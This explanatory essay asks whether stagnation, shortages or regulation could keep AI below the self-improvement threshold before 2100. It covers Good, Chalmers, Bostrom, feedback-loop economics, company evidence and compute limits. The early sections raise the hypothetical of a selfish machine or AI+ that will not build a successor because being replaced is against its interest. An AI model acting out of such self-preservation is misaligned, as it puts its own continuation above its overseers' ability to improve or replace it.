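# Could Stagnation or Regulation Prevent an Intelligence Explosion This Century?

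## What is the self-improvement threshold, and what could stand in its way?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence, far past human level, caused by AI systems improving AI. It would begin at the self-improvement threshold, the point at which AI contributes so much to AI research that progress keeps accelerating even if nobody adds researchers or chips. Below that point, AI can greatly help the people who build it without setting off an explosion, because each further speed-up requires more staff or hardware.

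Some obstacles could keep the world below the threshold without anyone intending it. These accidental obstacles include a war, a chip shortage, and a long, severe slowdown in all research. A deliberate obstacle is a law, treaty, ban or agreed pause intended to keep the world below the threshold. Much of the vocabulary for discussing both kinds comes from a short argument made in the 1960s and a philosopher's attempt in 2010 to make it rigorous.

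### The argument for an explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. The result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough for people to control. Later writers often drop that condition. Good opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

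The idea of a threshold appears as early as Good's 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He reasoned that once a machine is "good enough", people can have it design a better one, and the explosion starts from there. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) sketched a route. People would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would give them one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and spending slightly more would give them a baby Newton. They would then educate it, teach it how it works, and ask it for a larger and far more economical design. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

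That essay also contains two early ideas about what might go wrong. First, machines might reach a ceiling where they cannot produce better ones, in which case they would search libraries, translate and write music at great speed but without much inspiration. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. Second, a selfish machine might be able to produce a better one but not want to be replaced by it. He hoped to avoid this problem by letting the machine improve itself instead.

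David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, built his analysis around that difference. His terms are these. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. AI will arrive before long, absent defeaters.
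2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" within decades.

Chalmers supports the first premise by appealing to the brain, which appears to be a machine that people could eventually simulate closely, and to evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. He supports the second by observing that engineers can usually extend a method that works, so if machine learning yields AI, a better learning algorithm should soon yield AI+. The third premise is Good's argument, and Chalmers identifies the assumption it depends on. He calls this assumption a proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability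 to design intelligent systems.

The thesis can be stated mathematically. Let G(x) measure how good a system x is at some task, such as programming, and let G′(x) be the highest G that x could give to a system it builds. Suppose that people can build a system δ times as good as themselves, with δ greater than 1, and that G′ rises at least in proportion to G from then on. Each new system can then build one at least δ times as good as itself, so after n generations systems are at least δⁿ times as good as people. If δ is 1.1, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. But returns could diminish. In an example Chalmers gives, a first gain of 10 per cent leads only to a gain of 5 per cent, the next to 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total gain then never exceeds about 21 per cent, and no explosion occurs.

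None of Chalmers's three levels is exactly the self-improvement threshold. AI+ is a level of ability, while the threshold concerns how AI's ability affects the pace of research. AI could reach either one without the other. Chalmers notes that the process could in principle start from a system well below human level overall, as long as that system could design a better one. And a superhuman system might leave the pace unchanged if the next improvement were even harder to find. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, states the condition as intelligence growing faster than the difficulty of each further improvement. Economists have since made the condition precise, and critics such as the philosopher David Thorstad doubt that AI research will meet it.

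### What "absent defeaters" leaves out

Each of Chalmers's three premises assumes that there are no defeaters, and any obstacle to an intelligence explosion that people could cause, suffer or remove has to count as one. Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops an intelligent system, whether a person or a machine, from exercising its ability to create other intelligent systems. If he had defined it as anything that stops an explosion, his argument would reduce to the trivial claim that there will be an explosion unless something prevents it. His definition requires that the ability exist and that something keep people or machines from using it. A ceiling on intelligence and diminishing returns are therefore not defeaters. Chalmers calls these "structural obstacles", and they would make a premise false.

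Chalmers's examples of defeaters are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war could set technology back enormously. People might lose interest in building AI, or they might conclude that an explosion would be bad and stop the research by legal, financial or military means. On Chalmers's view, someone who has the capacity to do something will do it if they want to enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable. A capacity can therefore go unused because of motivational defeaters, such as disinclination and active prevention, or situational ones, such as disasters and shortages of resources. Either kind can occur before AI, between AI and AI+, or after AI+, when the relevant motives may be those of machines. An AI+ might decline to build its successor because its designers made it that way, or because it works out that a successor is not in its interest.

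Chalmers acknowledges in a footnote that there is no sharp line between circumstances that stop someone from exercising a capacity and circumstances in which the capacity was never there. He gives resource limitations as a case that might fall on either side. If crossing the threshold took a hundred times more chips than all the world's factories can make, one could call that bad luck for a civilisation able to build superintelligence, or one could deny that it was able to. He sets the problem aside because his argument does not depend on it. It matters more for a forecast, where the useful test is whether time and money would end the shortage. If ten years of investment would end it, the shortage is a delay, but if no feasible investment would, it is for practical purposes a ceiling.

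Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are more likely than other kinds, but he finds it far from obvious that there will be any defeaters, and he doubts that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. His only evidence is an anecdote. When he raised the matter with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI, because doing so would make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. He says less about disasters. The philosopher Jesse Prinz objected that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might wipe out humanity before an explosion could happen. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered "Perhaps so, perhaps not" and settled for the limited conclusion that there will be an explosion if there are no defeaters. So even if his argument is sound, it gives no probability that an explosion will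 happen.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) list four similar "speed bumps": an end to Moore's law (the long-running trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years), the exhaustion of easy discoveries, the collapse of society, and disinclination, which includes active prevention. The first two are a useful addition because they need no dramatic event. Progress could fade even if every laboratory stayed open and everyone in it still wanted to succeed. The label "speed bumps" is more questionable because it implies only a delay, and people disagree about whether a collapse or a worldwide ban would be temporary obstacles.

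### Accidental and deliberate obstacles

Situational defeaters are often accidental, like an asteroid strike, and motivational ones are often deliberate, like a treaty against building ever larger AI systems. But a motivational defeater can also be accidental. If AI companies lost money for a decade, investors drifted away and bright students chose other fields, the will to build AI would be gone, even though nobody had set out to keep the world below the threshold.

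A chip shortage caused by export controls is harder to classify as accidental or deliberate. Suppose one government bans the sale of advanced chips to a rival, and the rival's laboratories run short. The government intended the shortage, but only to make the rival fall behind, and it may well hope to cross the threshold first. If nobody crosses as a result, the obstacle is still accidental, because the government was not trying to stop everyone from crossing. If the two governments instead agreed to restrict chips everywhere in order to halt AI, the same shortage would be a deliberate obstacle.

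A ban prompted by an accident is a deliberate obstacle. Suppose an AI system causes a catastrophe and governments respond by outlawing further development. The catastrophe explains why they acted, but the ban is what holds back development, and they keep it in force for that purpose. If the catastrophe also destroyed the main chip factories, there would be both a deliberate and a non-deliberate obstacle, and the ban might look far more effective than it was until someone rebuilt the factories.

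Whether a regulation counts as a deliberate or an accidental obstacle depends on the purpose of the people who keep it in place. Laws on electricity, privacy or copyright could deprive AI research of resources even if no legislator had thought about superintelligence. Bostrom allows for this when he speaks of institutions that block development "whether by design or as an unintended consequence". Purpose also affects how an obstacle is likely to end. An accidental obstacle has few defenders and usually many people trying to remove it, while a deliberate one has defenders for as long as they believe in it and have the power to enforce it.

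### Impossible, delayed, or not this century

People who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming may mean that it is impossible, that it will come later than enthusiasts expect, or that it is possible but will not come by 2100. The claim that it is impossible needs a structural argument, such as Good's ceiling or returns that diminish too fast. Treaties and shortages are irrelevant to that claim, because they can only hold back something that is possible. Claims that it will come late, or not by 2100, rest on such obstacles or on the sheer difficulty of the task. Bostrom asks doubters of any new technology to decide whether they are sceptical about feasibility or only about timescales, and often it is only timescales.

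An obstacle delays an explosion if the world crosses the threshold later than it otherwise would have. It prevents one, in the sense used here, only if the world has not crossed by 2100. If the crossing would have come in year T without the obstacle, and the obstacle delays it by D years, then prevention requires T + D to fall after 2100. A ten-year delay is enough if T is 2092, but if T is 2035, the delay must be more than 65 years. The same moratorium could therefore prevent an explosion or only postpone it, depending on a date that nobody knows. If T itself is after 2100, the world would not have crossed this century anyway, so no obstacle prevented it. Chalmers allows for that possibility, since he claims only "within centuries" in his first premise.

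Stagnation or regulation would prevent an intelligence explosion this century even if it only delayed one until 2101. Bostrom considers whether humanity might settle on a permanent technological plateau, which would require a worldwide refusal to go further that lasted tens of thousands of years or more. Some of his reasons for finding such a long halt implausible don't apply to a halt of several decades.

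### Does every possible technology arrive in the end?

The suspicion that obstacles can only cause delay rests on a general idea about technology, which Bostrom formulated as the technological completion conjecture. He conjectures that unless scientific and technological development efforts "effectively cease", humanity will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. "Possible" here means consistent with physical law and material constraints. He compares research effort to sand poured into a large box that represents all those capabilities. How the sand is poured determines where it piles up first, but with enough sand the box fills. On this view, a neglected technology eventually arrives by a roundabout route, or instruments and general understanding improve until producing it takes very little effort.

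If the conjecture is true and self-improving AI is possible, slowing research or diverting it to other subjects can only delay the capability. Only an effective end to research as a whole could prevent it permanently. But the conjecture contains no dates, and a severe enough slowdown could delay the capability beyond this century. Suppose that in 2026 the threshold is 20 years of research away at the current pace. At half that pace, the world would cross it around 2066. The pace would have to fall below about 27 per cent of its current level, and stay there, to delay the crossing beyond 2100.

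Even if the full conjecture is true, it implies only that a civilisation would gain the means to cross the threshold. Bostrom points out that obtaining a capability does not mean using it in any particular way, or at all. A civilisation might know how to build a self-improving AI but choose not to, which would be a motivational defeater.

The claim may not be empirical at all. Bostrom insists that it is not a tautology and describes two ways it could be false. First, some technology might be compatible with physics but so difficult that endless effort would never produce it. He suggests elsewhere in the essay that such a technology would have to be a huge system that tolerates no errors, which engineers could neither reach by trial and error nor assemble from separately tested parts. Second, some technology might be within reach but never be developed, even though research in general continues.

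He is right as a point of logic, but the conjecture is hard to test. It sets no deadline, so a defender can say that any missing capability has yet to come. If progress peters out, the defender can say that efforts had effectively ceased, and if a particular device never appears, that the capability was not important or not basic. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry, *Technological completion conjecture*, drops the words "important" and "basic" and refers to all capabilities that the laws of physics allow. That claim is stronger and much harder to believe, since physics allows a great many things that nobody will ever bother to make. History gives the general idea some support, because technical knowledge has mostly accumulated from one generation to the next, with regional exceptions. But the historical record covers only what people built, so it can't show how many possible technologies they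 passed over.

A deliberate ban could make Bostrom's conjecture false in the second of his two ways. If the world permanently outlawed self-improving AI and never developed it, but continued its medicine and physics, that would be a counterexample. Nobody can therefore cite the conjecture as proof that such a ban must fail, because the conjecture includes the claim that all such bans fail. Bostrom gives a separate argument for doubting that a ban could last. The unwillingness to develop the technology would have to be strong enough to overcome a powerful drive towards innovation, bind every country and every underground group, and last for tens of thousands of years without relying on methods, such as total surveillance, that would themselves transform the human condition. A ban that only had to last until 2100 would need to hold for about 74 years, but getting it adopted and making it bind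 everyone would be no easier.

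## How near is AI research to the threshold?

How long an obstacle must last to prevent an intelligence explosion this century depends on when the world would otherwise cross the threshold. Any estimate of that date must start with how strongly AI now speeds up its own improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for crossing the threshold that researchers could check if AI companies published the right data. Its rough assessment in September 2026 was that AI research had not reached the threshold but seemed to be getting closer.

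### The feedback loop

Researchers and AI systems both work to find better algorithms. These raise algorithmic efficiency, meaning a developer needs less training compute (the arithmetic used to train a model) to reach a given level of capability. The developer can then use the same chips to train a more capable AI, which adds to the research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues measure each step by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output that results from a 1 per cent change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. If 10 per cent more researchers made about 5 per cent more discoveries, the elasticity would be about 0.5. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop, and progress accelerates without outside help if

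return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1.

The return to research accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Let a be the elasticity of new improvements with respect to the efficiency already achieved, and b their elasticity with respect to research effort. Let c and d be the second and third terms of the condition. Efficiency grows at an increasing rate only if new improvements rise more than in proportion to existing efficiency, so a + bcd must exceed 1. If a is below 1, as the historical evidence suggests, this is equivalent to b/(1 − a) × c × d > 1, where b/(1 − a) is the return to research. The harder new ideas are to find, the lower a and the return are. When growth is steady, the return equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and outsiders can estimate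 both rates.

A loop below the threshold can still greatly speed up progress. If its strength is 0.5, an initial 1 per cent gain in efficiency leads to a further 0.5 per cent, then 0.25 per cent, and so on, for a total of 2 per cent. By the same arithmetic, such a loop would eventually double the rate of progress that growing numbers of people and chips could sustain on their own, and the rate would then level off. At a strength above 1, each round adds more than the one before.

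I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because even an AI that could do all AI research might face returns that diminish too fast for an explosion. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. Crossing the threshold here means meeting their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which is a weaker event.

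### What the available numbers imply

Cunningham and colleagues use a value of about 1 for the return to research. One estimate is that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and they assume that research effort has also tripled every year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. When they compare models' scores with the logarithm of their training compute, they get a slope of about 6.5. They also use this slope for the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, assuming that better algorithms help in the same way as more compute.

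The condition is then 1 × c × 6.5 > 1, so c must exceed 0.154, which means each extra point on the index must add about 15 per cent to research effort. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive models from the AI company Anthropic.

There is almost no direct evidence about c, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from staff surveys. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. If that is right, each point added ln 4 / 16, or about 9 per cent, to their productivity, and the strength of the loop is about 0.56.

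This verdict depends heavily on the return to research, as the following calculations show. They keep the other two estimates fixed.

| Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per index point | Strength of the loop if the actual gain is about 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.84 |
| 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 |

The loop reaches the threshold at a return of about 1.8, which is within the range of published estimates. The value of 2.1 assumes that research effort triples each year while algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold, which gives ln 10 / ln 3. The tenfold estimate, also cited by Cunningham and colleagues, covers the whole process of developing a model. Another estimate, for the first stage of training at the largest scale, is 2.5-fold growth a year, which gives a return of only 0.83. The growth of research effort is just as uncertain. OpenAI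 reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year and progress is no faster than estimated, the return is lower.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Even an accurate figure would overstate the effect on research as a whole, because human labour is only one input. But 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, and the latest points are probably worth more than the earliest. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

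Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate c from spending. If a company allocates its research budget efficiently, c equals the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by an exponent that measures how well a more capable model substitutes for more copies of a weaker one. Older studies imply an exponent between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers for c to reach 0.154. At 0.15, even the whole budget would fall slightly short. No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues suspect it is still low. By this method, the threshold looks further away than the staff survey suggests, although the exponent comes from old models and combines two studies of different tasks.

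AI research might also cross the threshold only temporarily. If AI improves only some of the algorithms used in training, the others will eventually hold back overall efficiency and the acceleration will end, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

A model published in October is more favourable to an explosion, partly because it addresses a different question. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether recent trends would eventually produce self-sustaining acceleration with chips and staff fixed, not whether the loop is strong enough already. In this model, AI must take over research tasks fast enough and become cheaper to run fast enough. Each requirement has its own return, which must exceed 1, and the central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for running costs. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at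 random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of draws. Tadepalli chose the input ranges to span the published evidence, and warns that this figure is therefore not the probability of an explosion. Still, a loop that is too weak today could pass the threshold later without any change in the underlying trends.

### Evidence from inside the companies

Anthropic has published an index of how much of its AI research and development AI carries out with only high-level human supervision. The share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI. Tadepalli explains that Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each. Anthropic published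 only the totals. The share also doesn't directly measure the strength of the feedback loop, since the first quarter of the work that a company hands over to AI may contribute least to progress.

The speed of progress is more informative. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. A private version of the same document was less certain, Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. The commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives two later figures from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its models: at least 1.5 in the card for Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 in one for a Haiku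 model. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave an outside estimate after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and attributed most of it to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic had probably passed the mark its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration", thezvi reports.

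One might expect the pace of progress to double below the self-improvement threshold as well as on the way past it, because a loop with a strength of only 0.5 could eventually produce a doubling. METR could rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but the threshold concerns what would happen if compute and staff stopped growing, and nobody has tested that.

The productivity reports in the same assessment are harder to reconcile with a weak loop. The Indian Express reports that staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A doubling adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the logarithm of productivity. At 15 per cent a point, the latest models would meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition if they were less than about 4.6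 points above Mythos 5. But the reports come from informal polls and interviews, and they share the fourfold figure's weakness, since people may be 12 times as productive at their own tasks while the company's research advances only twice as fast.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the findings harder to verify but said full disclosure could show others how to go faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also noted METR's conclusion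 that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

Brinsa notes that METR's judgement about pace also concerns well-specified tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think that narrow abilities of this kind, such as optimising code, may accelerate well before the broader abilities that matter to the economy. Rapid progress confined to coding and mathematics might cross the threshold in algorithmic efficiency without leading to superintelligence.

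Trends in task length also suggest rapid progress. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. According to the METR figures that Tadepalli uses, the horizon doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days from 2023. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. Tadepalli also cites an estimate that 46 per cent of the growth comes from better software and the rest from more compute. If that estimate is right, the horizon would grow much more slowly without a growing supply of chips.

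Horizons become harder to measure as they lengthen. METR's method relies on tasks that skilled people have been timed on, so measuring a horizon of several months would require tasks on which people had spent several months. If a model completes almost all the existing tasks, we can conclude only that its horizon is long. Chan and colleagues add that success on benchmarks does not always raise productivity in real work, and that GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

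For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The participants agreed that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when it would happen, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading companies. The interviews are weak evidence of how common these views are, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of them came through personal contacts or recommendations. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, so the public might not see the most relevant evidence until well after these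 models had been developed. The models behind METR's findings were also unreleased.

### Would the acceleration last?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that self-improvement could continue for long enough to leave human intelligence far behind. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the claim that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs correspondingly strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow instead: good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and resources and physical laws impose limits.

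Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip only by spending far more money and labour. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not remove the difficulty, which lies in the problems themselves.

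He also argues that intelligence has grown much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad objects that Chalmers supports a global claim with local evidence. Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who designed nothing comparable. At most, this shows that a small difference in ability made a large difference to the result at one early moment, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Thorstad points to population growth, which was exponential or faster for much of the twentieth century.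 A model published in 1960 projected an infinite population by 2026.

The best reply is that, although ideas get harder to find, the research workforce might grow fast enough to compensate. Chan and colleagues consider the case in which AI does all AI research and each doubling of software quality doubles the effective workforce. The second and third terms of Cunningham and colleagues' condition then multiply to 1, so whether the condition is met depends only on the return to research. A study that they cite used historical data from three areas of AI and found central estimates of this return between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values, each doubling of software quality would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as at the start. This assumes that the return stays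 the same and that nothing else, such as a lack of chips or data, slows progress.

Slow gains in intelligence do not rule out acceleration, because the condition for it does not depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. The Epoch index also rises by roughly the same amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, but research can still accelerate if each extra point adds enough to research effort.

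Thorstad has a stronger case about how long the acceleration would last. For two of the three areas, the range of plausible returns extends below 1. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the supply of compute was growing rapidly when the data were collected, which may have inflated the estimates. They also acknowledge that the return must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. Nobody knows how far capability could rise before then. Ord (2026) adds in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero, although growth could still be faster than exponential without this.

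These arguments weigh heavily against the most extreme scenarios, such as a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. They are weaker against the claim that AI research will cross the threshold and carry AI well past human level before it slows. Thorstad's paper was also published before AI was writing most of the code at the companies that build it. There is now better evidence that the loop is getting stronger, but still very little that it would stay strong through many rounds of improvement.

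### When might the threshold come?

Published forecasts mostly give dates for events related to the threshold. One of the shortest is thezvi's naive extrapolation that AI could be less than a year from full recursive self-improvement, though thezvi allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. The doubling that METR found came several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. Chan and colleagues cite some tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI completes research projects that take people months. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028.

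Other forecasters have been more cautious. In an August 2025 METR study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave a median of 8 per cent. The study measured progress by the growth of effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency. Older surveys cited by Thorstad asked about human-level AI. In one from 2016, the median researcher gave a 50 per cent chance of it arriving by 2050 and 90 per cent by 2070. In another, the median answers for the same probabilities were 40 and 100 years.

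None of these events is the same as crossing the threshold. An AI could build its successor without progress accelerating, if each successor was only slightly better than the last and harder to build. Progress could triple in speed and then level off. Human-level AI in every field is harder to achieve than AI that is good at AI research, so the threshold could come earlier than the surveys suggest. The people who expect the shortest timelines often work at AI companies, so they have better information but also benefit if others believe them.

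The forecasts also make different assumptions about obstacles. An extrapolation assumes that the trend continues, so it gives a date for the case where no obstacle interrupts it. Someone who gives an overall probability should already have allowed for wars, shortages and bans, so adding a further delay to their forecast would count some obstacles twice.

The table below lists four possible dates for crossing the threshold if there were no obstacle. The middle column gives the delay needed to push the crossing past 2100. The last column is for an obstacle that only slows progress, starting at the end of 2026. For the crossing to fall after 2100, the average pace of progress would have to stay below the share shown of the pace expected without the obstacle.

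| Crossing without an obstacle | Delay needed | Average pace must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | More than 70 years | 5% |
| 2040 | More than 60 years | 19% |
| 2050 | More than 50 years | 32% |
| 2070 | More than 30 years | 59% |

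## Could shortages of computing power, data or money stall AI?

AI companies have improved their models largely by training them on ever more chips, at ever greater cost. This spending can't keep growing at its recent pace for long, because the economy that pays for it grows far more slowly. Whether a slowdown would keep the world below the self-improvement threshold depends on how well AI researchers could make up for slower growth in chips. Human labour or data might also run short before chips do.

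### How fast the inputs have grown

The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Compute grew because developers ran more chips at once, bought better chips and trained for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth to longer training. Training times have little room left to grow, since runs much longer than a year are unlikely under current conditions.

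Growth in the supply of AI chips has already slowed. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, though Epoch AI cautions that they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Leading developers have increased their computing power faster than chip production alone would allow by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total tripled. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used only 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If their combined computing power started at 20 per cent of the world's total and quadrupled each year while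 the total tripled, it would reach about 80 per cent within five years. After that, it could grow little faster than the total.

### What could end the growth

Electricity is one limit. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so capacity tripled each year. Five more years of tripling would bring it to about 460 gigawatts, close to the average electricity consumption of the United States. A shortage of power has not stopped this growth yet. Developers can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years, and the capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But tripling can't go on for many more years, even if local opposition to data centres fades.

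AI chips depend on a few suppliers. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, largely in Taiwan, which exposes the supply to war as well as to ordinary shortages. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all the high-bandwidth memory these processors need. A new factory takes years to build and equip, so supply can't respond quickly to a jump in demand. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. But high prices also pay for new factories, so a shortage of this kind should last roughly as long as they take to build. Supply can also grow quickly at times. The computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

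Investors could cut funding for AI before the power or the chips run out. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year and consumes most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI developers finance much of their own spending from outside investment, so this spending depends on what investors expect AI to earn. Those expectations had some support in the first quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion.

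Even patient investors can't spend more than the world produces. A trillion dollars is almost 1 per cent of gross world product, and the large cloud companies have been raising their spending by about 70 per cent a year. If all AI spending grew that fast and the economy grew little, it would take up 10 per cent of world output by about 2031 and all of it by about 2035. The limit would rise if AI made the economy grow much faster. Epoch AI thinks only such an acceleration could sustain fourfold growth in the leading developers' compute once they have used up the spare capacity.

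Compute would keep growing even if spending on AI chips stopped growing. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year. If that trend held and spending stayed flat, the total computing power of the new chips bought each year would grow at the same rate.

### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

To estimate the delay, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency, A, improves through experiments, which also need compute, E:

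rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ.

β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Compute therefore raises the horizon in two ways, through bigger training runs and through better algorithms. Both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the horizon.

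They then applied OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, four years later than if compute kept growing at its old rate. The delay in completing them 80 per cent of the time would be seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

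As a check, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The horizon rose with training compute roughly as the theory requires, with some levelling off among the largest models. If that levelling off is real, delays would be longer, with one-week tasks delayed by seven years instead of two.

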